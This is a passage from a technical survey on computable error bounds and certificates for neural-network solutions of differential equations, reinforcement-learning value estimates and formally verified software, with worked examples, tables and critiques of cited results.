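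These functions get steeper as $n$ grows, so the proposed remedy adds a penalty to the loss when the network's slope exceeds a fixed limit $L$. A function that is zero at the sample points and has slope at most $L$ cannot exceed $L/(2n)$ between them. The remedy is based on a more general theorem that if the residual over the whole domain shrinks to zero, the approximations converge to the true solution exactly when they stay within a compact set. Roughly, this means that they cannot oscillate faster and faster without limit.

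The convergence theorem for slope-limited networks assumes that functions with nearly equal values have nearly equal residuals, which is false for equations with second derivatives. The false solution for the string has a slope of at most 0.0016, while the true solution's slope reaches 0.5, so a limit on slope would not exclude the false one. But the false solution's residual changes between sample points at rates of up to 628 per unit length. Guaranteeing a solution for the string from sampled residuals therefore requires limiting that rate, which means limiting the network's third derivative.

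### Why the check comes after training

Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025) argue in *Trustworthy AI in Numerics* that no general theorem can guarantee that training always finds an accurate network. Such a theorem would make checks unnecessary. Existing theory often shows that an accurate network exists, but training still has to find it by minimizing a loss.

Haugen and colleagues cite results on minimization problems much simpler than training a network, including linear programs and the LASSO, a regression method that penalizes large coefficients. In these results, an algorithm can request its input data to any finite precision but never receives exact values, as is normal in floating-point computing. For some classes of problem, algorithms can then approximate a minimizer to any accuracy coarser than a sharp threshold, but no algorithm can reliably reach a finer accuracy. Even randomized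 algorithms succeed below the threshold with probability at most one half. The threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the class. Haugen and colleagues expect the same obstacle in training a network, and conclude that guarantees have to come from a posteriori bounds.

These worst-case results about classes of problems rule out a general guarantee that training will succeed, but they do not show that it fails on a particular equation such as the heat equation. Haugen and colleagues accept that a full analysis of training may be feasible in very special cases. A check avoids the obstacle because it only measures the residual of one finished network and does not have to find a minimizer. Even so, Haugen and colleagues caution that an error bound may exist without any algorithm that can compute it.

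### From a trained network to a certificate

Haugen and colleagues work through the heat equation $\partial_t u = \kappa\,\Delta u$, where $\Delta$ adds up the second derivatives in space and $\kappa$ sets how fast heat spreads. The temperature is $g$ at the start and zero on the boundary of a box whose sides run from −1 to 1. Their first step is an energy estimate, which links the error to the residual:

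$$\max_t \|u - v\| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\pi\sqrt{\kappa}}\,\|\partial_t v - \kappa\,\Delta v\| \;+\; \|v(\cdot,0) - g\|.$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, counting time, and each norm is the square root of an integral of a square. The right-hand side contains only the approximation $v$ and the known data. In their example, with one space dimension and $\kappa = 1/\pi^2$, the stability constant is $\sqrt{2}$. The estimate requires $v$ to be exactly zero on the boundary, so they multiply the network's output by $1 - x^2$.

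The integrals run over infinitely many points, so the next step is to bound how much the integrand can change between evaluations. The algorithm divides space and time into small boxes and evaluates the network at the center of each one. In a ReLU network, each unit has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 0 for negative ones. If a unit's input is 0.3 at the center of a box and cannot move by more than 0.1 within the box, its slope stays at 1 throughout the box. Only units whose slope might change within the box add uncertainty. The algorithm identifies these units in the first layer, uses the result to bound how far the inputs to the second layer can move, and continues layer by layer. The heat equation involves second derivatives of the network, and bounding how much these change requires third derivatives, so networks for this equation use smoother units that raise the positive part of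 the input to at least the third power.

With these bounds they can rigorously estimate the squared norm of the network's output. They square the output at the center of each box, multiply by the box's volume, and add up the results. The derivative bounds limit the error in each box, and the total error shrinks to zero as the boxes shrink. With boxes of side 0.01, the estimate for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units is 1.354 with an error bound of 0.032, so the squared norm lies between 1.321 and 1.387. This does not yet give any information about the output's distance from the true solution.

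To bound that distance, they apply the same integration to the two terms on the right of the energy estimate. They compute a squared norm of 0.0000134 for the equation's residual, with an error bound of 0.0000006, and 1.0253 for the initial misfit, with an error bound of 0.0050. The energy estimate then bounds the solution error by about 1.02. The true solution has norm 1 at the start, so an approximation that is zero everywhere would have a slightly better bound of 1.

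The initial misfit is probably an error in the table or the calculation. Dividing the exact solution by $1 - x^2$ gives a function with a squared norm of 1.350, close to the trained network's 1.354. A network that accurate should start close to $g$. A missing power of ten would explain the discrepancy. As printed, the example demonstrates rigorous integration but doesn't give a useful bound on the solution error.

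In the last step, the algorithm compares the bound with the tolerance. If the bound is smaller, it accepts the network, which proves that the network's error is within the tolerance. Otherwise it halves the boxes and tries again. The algorithm for a single network never rejects it, although Haugen and colleagues describe inaccurate networks as rejected. It can run forever, even on a network whose true error is within the tolerance, because the residual bound may be larger than the error. Someone with only one network therefore has to decide when to stop. To avoid this, Haugen and colleagues check a sequence of networks in parallel and stop at the first one that passes. This works if networks in the sequence get arbitrarily close to the true solution, including its second derivatives in space.

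### Certified bounds on five equations

Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the integrals by bounding the largest residual anywhere in the domain. They use verification software that computes the range of a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, or searches the region for a violation of a proposed limit. Because the bound covers every point, including those between samples, they need no separate smoothness condition.

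For Poisson's equation on the unit square, which describes the sag of a stretched membrane, the software shows that the misfit never exceeds 0.0321 and that the boundary values are off by at most 0.0000174. The certified error is $0.0321/8 + 0.0000174 = 0.00403$. The constant 1/8 is the sag of the string under a unit load. It is valid here because a membrane held on all four sides cannot sag further than a string held at two ends.

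The reference errors in the table come from exact or accurate numerical solutions, which the certification itself does not use.

| Equation | Certified bound | Reference error | Ratio | Time to bound the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two space dimensions | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 2.2 | 45 minutes |
| Heat, one space dimension | 0.0035 | 0.0027 | 1.3 | 34 minutes |
| Wave, one space dimension | 0.00047 | 0.00025 | 1.9 | 34 minutes |
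| Burgers, one space dimension | 0.187 | 0.064 | 2.9 | 43 minutes |
| Van der Pol oscillator, stiffest case | 0.232 | 0.0012 | 190 | not reported |

The norms differ between rows. For the heat equation, the paper's text and table give different norms for the reference error. Burgers' equation (a simple model of a fluid) and the Van der Pol oscillator are nonlinear. Across five versions of the oscillator, the certified bound was between 54 and about 360 times the reference error. A guarantee for a system that evolves over time has to allow for errors that grow as fast as the equation permits, even if the actual errors grow much more slowly.

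### Bounding a black box from simpler shapes

Ernst and colleagues estimate the dual norm of the residual, which is the most work that the unbalanced forces can do per unit of movement. Their method needs only the network's values and slopes at chosen points, whereas the methods above need its weights.

Suppose the problem is set on an irregular region that contains a simple shape and fits inside a rectangle. Any test movement confined to the inner shape is also permitted on the whole region, so the maximum over those movements is a lower bound on the region's maximum. Any movement permitted on the region is also permitted on the rectangle if everything outside the region stays still, so the maximum over the rectangle is an upper bound. Fast solvers exist for both the inner shape and the rectangle.

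The rectangle also permits movements that cross the true boundary, and these can make the upper bound very loose. For a physics-informed network on a disc, trained at 4,096 random points, the bound was about 100 times the true error. Ernst and colleagues tighten it with a penalty that in effect makes the material outside the region stiffer, so movements there take more energy. They prove that the bound approaches the exact dual norm as the stiffness grows, and on the disc they could bring it as close to the true error as they wished.

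The second test uses a square with a notch whose angle varies. One network, trained on finite element solutions for five of the angles, covers all of them. The stability constant is 4, which is one divided by the lowest conductivity in any direction. Without the penalty, the upper bound was about 10 times too large and barely changed with the shape. With a penalty of 100, it was close to the true error. Training took 927 seconds, and computing both bounds took 0.16 seconds per angle.

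A third network solves a time-dependent problem on a region shaped like the state of Arkansas. Training took roughly two hours, and computing the error bounds then took about 4 seconds. The constants in the two-sided relation are much less favorable here. Even a computationally intensive calculation on the true region gave bounds that differed from the true error by a factor of about 70, and the less intensive method cannot do better than that, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

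The theorem guarantees the upper bound only for an exact solution of the problem on the rectangle. A computer solves the problem on a mesh, which can make the computed bound too small. On a mesh with 128 divisions per side, the computed bound for the notched square fell as much as 20 percent below an accurate reference value. The shortfall was 0.8 percent with 512 divisions and disappeared with 1,024. Refining the mesh is straightforward, but the user gets no warning if it is still too coarse.

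### Values at single points

A small energy error can leave the value at a single point uncertain, because in two or more dimensions a tall, very thin spike can have almost no energy. To bound individual values, Anwer and colleagues have their network return a list $U$ of values at the nodes of a mesh. Straight-line interpolation fills in the rest, so the approximation cannot spike between nodes.

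On that mesh the finite element solution $U^*$ satisfies a linear system $AU^* = b$, and the network's residual is $r = b - AU$. Let $\ell$ be the list of weights that picks out the value at the point of interest, and solve $A^{\mathsf T} g = \ell$. Then

$$\ell^{\mathsf T}(U^* - U) = g^{\mathsf T} r,$$

which is a discrete version of the dual problem for the string's midpoint. It gives the error at that point exactly, including its sign. In a three-dimensional test, replacing a signed product of this kind by a product of norms gave a bound 17 times too large on the finest mesh.

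One test used a jet-engine bracket with 256 loads and 28 quantities of interest. All 7,168 intervals contained the finite element value. This follows from the algebra, so the result mainly confirms that the program works. The method saves time because the weights $g$ depend on the bracket and the chosen quantities but not on the load, so one can compute them once and reuse them. Certifying the network's answers for a new load took a median of 0.086 seconds, compared with 15.9 seconds for a fresh solution.

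The bracket intervals contain the finite element solution, which approximates the equation's exact solution. Extending them to contain the exact solution requires another bound, and Anwer and colleagues give one with fully computable constants only for a class of one-dimensional reaction-diffusion problems.

### Training on the bound itself

In all of these methods, training minimizes one quantity and certification computes another. *Astral* (2024) instead uses a functional majorant, the kind of computable upper bound described in the previous section, as the training loss. The network outputs both an approximate solution and the auxiliary field that the majorant needs, and training adjusts both to lower the bound. On two of the equations tested, the final bound averaged 1.5 to 1.7 times the true error. For Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, it was about 10 times the true error. In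 related work earlier that year, Fanaskov and colleagues found that majorants also made training more stable than the usual losses did for elliptic equations, which include those for the string and steady heat flow.

Optimizing a measure of quality often makes it less trustworthy, because the optimizer finds answers that score well without being good. The false solution for the string is an extreme example. A guaranteed bound stays valid under optimization because it holds for any admissible answer and any auxiliary field. If $v$ is that false solution, no choice of $y$ can bring the majorant $\|y - v'\| + \|1 + y'\|/\pi$ below 0.289, the true energy error. Training can lower the loss below that value only by improving $v$.

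This argument assumes exact integrals, and *Astral* notes that inexact ones can push the computed bound below the true error. This happens in the string example if we set $y = v'$ for the false solution and approximate both integrals using the 101 original sample points. At each of these points, $y - v'$ and $1 + y'$ are both zero, so the computed "upper bound" is zero, whereas exact integration gives 0.39. Evaluating the integrals at fresh points after training would catch this case, but a guarantee again requires a limit on how fast the integrand can change.

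### Dimension, depth, cost and constants

Haugen and colleagues' finest calculation covers one space dimension and time with 3.2 billion boxes, and took about 10 hours on one graphics processor. The same spacing in three space dimensions and time would need about $2 \times 10^{19}$ boxes, which would take around 7 million years at the same speed per box. Nobody would use such a fine uniform grid, and using coarser boxes where the network varies slowly would greatly reduce the number of boxes. But halving the side of every box in three space dimensions and time would still multiply their number by 16.

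Each box takes more computation when the network is deeper. In this method, the number of terms in a first-derivative bound roughly doubles with every hidden layer. Higher derivatives involve every way of grouping the differentiations, and there are 5 ways for a third derivative and 203 for a sixth. The paper therefore gives bounds for second and third derivatives only for networks with two hidden layers.

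Ernst and colleagues' checks take much less computation than training, but each one requires solving a finite element problem with about 250,000 unknowns. For a single linear equation, someone with finite element software could often solve the original problem directly, and Anwer and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no advantage in that case. The benefit comes from using one network for many loads, shapes or parameters, where checking each answer can take much less time than solving each problem again.

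Every bound also depends on a stability constant derived for a particular kind of equation, region and norm. For Poisson's equation, the constant takes only a line to justify, but in the Arkansas problem it makes even the best bounds very loose. Ernst and colleagues' theory covers only linear equations with exact boundary values and leaves nonlinear equations to future work. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations of optimal control, whose solutions give the value of acting as well as possible from each state, are generally nonlinear.

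## Bounding the error of learned value estimates in reinforcement learning

At each step in reinforcement learning, a system in some state takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the policy will collect from there on average, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if a policy earns 1 at every step forever, each state has a value of 100.

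The value function $V$ gives the value of every state. Many learning systems choose actions using an approximation $\hat V$, usually a neural network. One way to check $\hat V$ at a state is to run the policy from there and add up the rewards, averaging over many runs if the outcome is random. This is easy in a simulator, but a hospital can't evaluate an untested treatment policy this way without using it on patients.

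### The Bellman equation and its constant

The true value function satisfies a condition that relates each state to the next one:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Here $r(s)$ is the average reward for the policy's action in state $s$, and the expectation is over the next state $s'$. This is the Bellman equation. The Bellman residual of an approximation is the amount by which it fails the equation:

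$$\delta(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s')] - \hat V(s).$$

Writing $e = V - \hat V$ for the error and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\delta(s) = e(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[e(s')].$$

Let $M$ be the largest error in any state, ignoring signs, and $D$ the largest residual. Since $e(s) = \delta(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[e(s')]$, no error can exceed $D + \gamma M$, so $M \le D + \gamma M$. In the other direction, no residual can exceed $M + \gamma M$. Rearranging both gives

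$$\frac{D}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; M \;\le\; \frac{D}{1-\gamma}.$$

The stability constant is $1/(1-\gamma)$. It depends only on the discount factor $\gamma$, which the developer chose, so it is the same for a board game and a walking robot that use the same $\gamma$. Few of the differential equations in the previous sections have a constant this easy to find.

But the constant is large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a residual of 1, the largest error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every true value lies between 0 and 100 anyway, so an upper bound of 100 is useless. Guaranteeing every value to within 1 would require a residual of at most 0.01 in every state.

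*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) states these bounds and shows that both can be attained. It also states them for averages weighted by the policy's discounted visits to each state, but the proof of the upper bound needs weights that another step of the policy would leave unchanged. Suppose a path never returns to a state and the only nonzero residual is at the 1,000th state. The average error is then 1,000 times the average residual, which is ten times the stated limit.

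### Errors that cancel

The wide range comes from the minus sign in $\delta(s) = e(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[e(s')]$. Suppose a policy alternates between two states, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If $\hat V$ is too low by 1 in both states, the residual is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$. If it is too low by 1 in one state and too high by 1 in the other, the residual has magnitude 1.99, which is 199 times as large even though the errors are the same size.

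A value function that is wrong by the same amount everywhere therefore looks much better than one whose errors vary in sign. This is a problem because a neural network represents neighboring states similarly and so tends to make similar errors on them.

### One missing transition

The bound requires the residual in every state the policy can reach. Fujimoto and colleagues show what happens when it is missing in some of them, using an example with two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$. Every reward is zero, so every true value is too. The data contain a single transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$.

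If $\hat V(s_0) = 1{,}000$ and $\hat V(s_1) = 1{,}000/0.99 \approx 1{,}010.1$, the residual at $s_0$ is $0 + 0.99 \times 1{,}010.1 - 1{,}000 = 0$. The approximation then fits all the data exactly, but its error at $s_0$ is 1,000. Any other number would work in place of 1,000. Conversely, when $\hat V(s_0)$ has its correct value of 0, a wrong value at $s_1$ can make the residual at $s_0$ arbitrarily large.

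The false solution for the string fitted its equation at every sample point in the same way, but there the user could evaluate the residual at new points. Here the user needs to know what happens after $s_1$, and the data do not contain it. More generally, the error at a state is a discounted sum of the residuals at that state and all the states the policy visits afterwards:

$$e(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s_0) + \gamma\,\delta(s_1) + \gamma^2\,\delta(s_2) + \cdots\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

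If one of those later residuals is unknown, the equation gives no limit on the error, even at states that are in the data.

### The test on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues then tested whether the residual could be used in place of the error in practice. They used five simulated robots whose motion involves no randomness. This let them compute the residual exactly from recorded transitions and find true values almost exactly by restarting the simulator from a given state and running the policy for 1,000 steps.

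They compared three ways of training a network. Bellman residual minimization reduces the squared residual by adjusting the estimates for both the current state and the next one. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts the current state's estimate while holding the next state's fixed, using a copy of the network that it updates during training. Monte Carlo training fits the network to the rewards that actually followed, without using the Bellman equation.

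With one million transitions from the policy under evaluation, residual minimization generally had the smallest residual but typically the largest value error. On the humanoid robot, its mean squared residual was 1.11, compared with 45.58 for fitted Q-evaluation, but its value error was 6 percent of the average true value, compared with 2 percent for fitted Q-evaluation.

Missing data cannot explain all of this. In a smaller experiment, they trained and tested on the 1,000 transitions of a single run, which included every relevant transition. These are the results for a running robot called HalfCheetah:

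| Training method | Average residual | Average value error | Error divided by residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimization | 0.41 | 23.39 | 57 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 | 12 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1 |

The ranking by residual is the exact reverse of the ranking by error, so anyone who had only the residuals would have chosen the worst network. Monte Carlo training had an advantage because, without randomness, the rewards that follow a state add up to its true value. Across the five robots, the ratio of error to residual ranged from 0.72 to 77, which covers most of the range that the theory allows.

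The results were worse with off-policy data, which come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the robot's actions while still trying to evaluate the noise-free policy. For the humanoid, the residual of the network trained by residual minimization fell from 1.11 to 0.07 at the highest noise level, while its value error rose from 6 to 63 percent. On the same noisy data, fitted Q-evaluation had a residual of 484 but a value error of 10 percent. It was more accurate on every off-policy dataset, although the averages for HalfCheetah exclude several runs in which it diverged.

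The residual did have one legitimate use, which was to help rank networks trained by residual minimization and tested on on-policy data. Among these networks, the correlation between residual and error was between 0.74 and 0.99, probably because networks trained in the same way have similar biases. On off-policy data, the correlation was negative for all five robots when the training sets had different noise levels.

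*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the comparison in a model of economic growth. The data covered only 11 of the 4,795 feasible state-action pairs. Residual minimization reached a residual about 1,500 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation, but the average value errors were 7.38 and 7.31, and the difference was well within the noise. Nearly all of the pairs in that average were missing from the data, so this result mainly confirms the problem of coverage. Neither method was useful for making decisions, because the actions they recommended matched the best ones in only 6 to 8 percent of states.

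### Random outcomes hide the residual

The robot experiments avoided another difficulty, which arises when the next state is random. A single transition is then not enough to calculate the residual, because the Bellman equation averages over next states. One transition gives only the temporal-difference error, $r + \gamma\hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$, calculated with the observed next state. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains that the average of this error is the residual, but the average of its square is the squared residual plus a variance. The variance depends on $\hat V$, so minimizing the squared error can favor a wrong value estimate.

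A simple game shows this. A fair coin toss decides whether the start state is followed by a state that pays 1 or one that pays −1, and then the game ends. The true values are 0 for the start state and 1 and −1 for the other two. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average squared temporal-difference error of these true values is 0.49. If we replace 1 and −1 with the wrong values 0.5 and −0.5, the error falls to about 0.25, and more data would not reverse this.

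Removing the variance requires two independent outcomes from the same state, which a log of past events rarely contains. One can instead train another model to predict the residual, but that model's error is unknown. Sometimes even unlimited data are not enough. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) cites Sutton and Barto's result that, when a learner sees only some features of each state, two environments can produce exactly the same observations and rewards even though the same value function has different Bellman errors in them.

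In supervised learning, a held-out set of labeled images gives a direct estimate of a classifier's error rate, as Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. The nearest equivalent for a policy is to reweight past runs by how likely the policy would have been to produce them, but this quickly becomes impractical as runs get longer. If the logged system chose between two actions by tossing a coin, only about one run in a million will match a given policy for 20 steps.

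### Choosing and correcting estimates without true values

Since 2022, researchers have mostly looked for tests that need less than the full residual. One approach multiplies the temporal-difference error by a test function of the state and action, called a critic, and averages the product. The variance term does not appear because the error is not squared. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) replaces the squared residual with a critic-weighted one to avoid that term.

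As with the string, it is hard to find a test function that exposes the error. The error itself would be ideal, but it is unknown, so van der Laan and colleagues approximate it with the differences between competing value estimates. If one estimate is close to the truth, its difference from a bad estimate is close to the bad estimate's error. Their method tests each estimate against all of these differences, subtracts from each result a penalty that depends on the size of the difference, and picks the estimate whose worst result is smallest.

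The guarantee compares the chosen estimate only with the best one available, so if every candidate is poor, the method will choose a poor one. The method also needs either a condition on how the policy's transitions interact with the data or an estimate of how often the policy would visit each recorded state and action. Neither can be confirmed from the log alone.

Another approach checks the Bellman equation only on average, within groups of states that have the same predicted value. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) shows how to estimate and reduce this grouped residual from off-policy data. The paper describes passing this check as a minimal requirement and "not a guarantee of value accuracy". Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and half of all states earn 1 at every step while the other half earn 0, so their values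 are 100 and 0. A network that predicts 50 everywhere passes the check, because the average reward plus the discounted prediction is $0.5 + 0.99 \times 50 = 50$.

Their bound on the value error therefore has a second term, the error of the best estimate that uses only the original prediction. This error is 50 in the example, and the user cannot compute it without the true values. Both terms are multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and by a factor that grows when the policy visits states that are rare in the data.

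*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) reduces the second term by using a small sample of data collected by running the policy. A model trained on that sample predicts where the value estimate is wrong, and the correction groups states by predicted error instead of predicted value. The method improved the original estimate in all the environments tested, including some where grouping by predicted value made it worse. Its guarantee depends on the error model's accuracy, so it shows when the correction should work but does not provide a number the user can rely on.

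### From value estimates to decisions

People usually want accurate values so that a system will choose good actions. The best achievable value function satisfies a version of the Bellman equation that takes the maximum over actions, and it lies within $D/(1-\gamma)$ of $\hat V$. If a policy always takes the action that looks best according to $\hat V$, its value also lies within $D/(1-\gamma)$ of $\hat V$. The policy therefore falls short of the best achievable value by at most $2D/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 times the largest residual when $\gamma = 0.99$.

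*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the standard bound on lost value in terms of value error, which has a factor of $2\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 198$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. If we first convert the residual into a value error and then apply this bound, the two factors multiply to 19,800. Bounding the lost value directly from the residual is also valid and gives a bound about 100 times tighter.

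### Bounds for systems that move continuously

When the equations of motion are known, the user can check the residual at every state, so missing data and random outcomes are no longer obstacles. Liu (2026) does this in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* for two equations from control theory. The solutions to these equations add up a cost over time instead of a reward, without a discount factor.

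Take a system that settles to rest on its own. It incurs a cost $\omega(x)$ per unit of time in state $x$, and $V(x)$ is the total cost until it comes to rest. Along any path, $V$ must fall at exactly the rate $\omega$, which is the Lyapunov equation. If an approximation $\hat V$ that is zero at rest falls at the rate $\omega - r$ instead, $r$ is its residual, and adding up along the path gives

$$V(x) - \hat V(x) = \int_0^\infty r\,dt.$$

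Without discounting, nothing limits this integral when the residual is merely small. A system can take infinitely long to come to rest, and Liu gives a residual that never exceeds a chosen tiny number but has an infinite total. The remedy is to compare the residual with the cost. If $|r(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\omega(x)$ everywhere, for some $\varepsilon$ below 1, the integral is at most $\varepsilon$ times the total cost, so

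$$|V(x) - \hat V(x)| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,V(x) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\hat V(x).$$

The last expression contains only the approximation, so the user can compute it.

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is the version for a system with controls, where $V^*$ is the lowest achievable total cost. Liu proves the same bounds for it, measuring the residual relative to the state-dependent part of the cost. The cost of the controller derived from $\hat V$ then exceeds $V^*$ by at most $2\varepsilon V^*/(1-\varepsilon)$. This result is useful because an accurate value function doesn't guarantee a good controller. The controller uses the slope of $\hat V$, which can be far from the slope of $V^*$ even when the values are close. Jones and Peet (2025), in *Bounding the Error of Value Functions in Sobolev Norm*, show that error bounds on approximate solutions don't necessarily carry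 over to the controller's performance, and use a norm that also measures errors in derivatives.

Liu tested the bounds on an inverted pendulum, using a network with 400 hidden units. Verification software proved the residual condition with $\varepsilon = 0.000033$ for the Lyapunov equation and 0.00022 for the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, so the controller's cost is within 0.044 percent of the best possible. Each proof took about two minutes on one graphics processor. Near the resting point, the residual and the cost both approach zero and the software cannot compare them reliably, so it bounds the residual's second derivatives instead.

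The software checked a square in which the angle and the angular speed both run from −1 to 1, but the guarantee covers only starting points in a region that the controlled pendulum cannot leave. The full square is not such a region. At the corner where both equal 1, the angle is still increasing, so the pendulum immediately leaves the square and enters unchecked states. The pendulum has only two state variables, and Liu says verification remains difficult in higher dimensions.

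Residual bounds for such equations predate their use with neural networks. In *Hamiltonian based a posteriori error estimation for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations*, Grüne and Dower treated problems with and without discounting. For those without discounting, they relied on the system's tendency to settle. With discounting, a bound on the residual again limits the error in every state. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a limit to find two boundaries for the set of states from which a system can reach a target, one guaranteed to lie inside the set and the other outside it.

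All these bounds take the reward or cost as given. Liu chose the pendulum's cost to be the squared distance from rest plus twice the square of the control force. An engineer who also cared about motor wear would need a different cost, but the residual would not show that wear had been left out. A value function can satisfy its Bellman equation exactly in every state even if the reward does not match what people want.

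## Proofs and other certificates delivered with the answer

To bound an error from a residual, the user has to evaluate the residual and know the stability constant. A solver can do most of this work instead by returning a certificate with its answer. A certificate is evidence that a simple, trusted procedure can check, and it guarantees a stated property if the check passes. The user doesn't have to trust the solver or know how it works, which makes certificates attractive when the solver is a neural network.

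Suppose someone wants to split 30 people into two teams with no two rivals on the same team. The specification, a precise statement of the property the answer must have, is that rule together with the list of rivals. If a program answers that such a split exists, its evidence, or witness, is the split itself, and the checker confirms that every pair of rivals on the list is on opposite teams. If the program answers that no such split exists, it can return a ring of rivals with an odd number of people, such as five people who are each a rival of the next, with the fifth a rival of the first. People have to alternate between teams around the ring, so the fifth ends up on the same team as the first, which breaks the rule because they are rivals.

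Checking the ring takes seconds, whereas checking every way to split the group would mean going through more than 500 million possibilities. Computer scientists call a program that returns a witness with every answer a certifying algorithm. If the check fails, the user learns only that the witness is bad, and the answer may still be right.

### A certificate for a linear program

Some certificates bound an error. Suppose a workshop makes $x$ tonnes of one product and $y$ tonnes of another, earns 3 and 2 per tonne, and has limited machines and materials:

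$$\text{maximize } 3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 4, \quad x + 3y \le 6, \quad x \le 3, \quad x, y \ge 0.$$

A solver proposes the plan $(2, 1)$, which satisfies every constraint and earns 8. To show how good this is, the solver also returns three multipliers, 2, 0 and 1, one for each of the first three constraints. Multiplying each constraint by its number and adding them up gives

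$$2(x + y) + 0(x + 3y) + 1(x) = 3x + 2y \;\le\; 2 \cdot 4 + 0 \cdot 6 + 1 \cdot 3 = 11.$$

The plan $(2, 1)$ earns 8 and no permitted plan can earn more than 11, so we can tell without finding the best plan that $(2, 1)$ is within 3 of the best possible profit. This difference of 3 is the duality gap, the same kind of quantity that bounded the error for the stretched string.

The checker must confirm that the plan satisfies the constraints, that no multiplier is negative, and that each coefficient in the combined left-hand side is at least as large as the matching one in the profit. It rejects the multipliers $(1, 0, 2)$ because they combine to $3x + y$, whose coefficient for $y$ is too small. Their limit of 10 is false, since the plan $(3, 1)$ earns 11. The multipliers $(3, 0, 0)$ pass but give a limit of 12. As with the trial fluxes for the string, a poor choice that passes the check gives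 a looser bound that is still true.

With $(3, 1)$ and the original multipliers, the gap is zero, so the plan is optimal. Every linear program that has a best answer also has multipliers that prove it best. Many harder problems lack this property. For example, if the workshop could make only whole tonnes, multipliers of this kind would sometimes leave a gap even for the best plan.

The duality gap bounds the lost profit with a stability constant of one. The bound applies only to the linear program with exactly these numbers. It doesn't limit the distance to the best plan, because very different plans can have nearly equal profits when two products earn almost the same.

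### Machine-checked proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq extend this idea to almost any statement expressible in a formal language. The witness is a proof broken into steps so small that a program called the kernel can check each one against fixed rules. De Moura, who created Lean, says users need to trust only this small kernel. Lean has several independent kernels, so users can check a proof with more than one.

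This arrangement suits language models, which often produce convincing nonsense. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a made-up proof does no harm because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to the final one. Because Lean checks the proof, people don't have to read those lines to know that the theorem follows.

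Unlike the duality gap, the proof check has only two outcomes, pass or fail. A million-line proof with one invalid step does not establish its conclusion, and the kernel does not estimate how close the proof is to being valid. A numerical bound must therefore be part of the statement being proved, for example that an error is at most 0.004.

### What Anthropic proved about 123 software libraries

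Programmers often test software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. A crash proves the software has a bug, but a million runs without a crash don't prove it is free of bugs, because the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem turned such tests into proofs. A fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic restated each test's expected outcome as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of that property, and Rocq's kernel checked it. The guarantee has definite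 limits:

| | What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Other ways of using the libraries |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Failures | Crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that cause no crash |
| Environment | A model of one RISC-V processor type running Linux, with one thread and a fixed memory budget | Other processors, several threads, and any difference between the model and a real machine |

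An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy this specification. A stronger specification would define the correct output. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows its published standard.

OpenNET reports that the proofs run to about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in a widely used XML parser that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Claude patched bugs as it went, so some of the proofs apply only to the repaired code and give no assurance to someone running the old version.

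A proof about a compiled program also means that users don't have to trust the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this but notes that users must still trust the models of the processor and of Linux, which need checking by other means.

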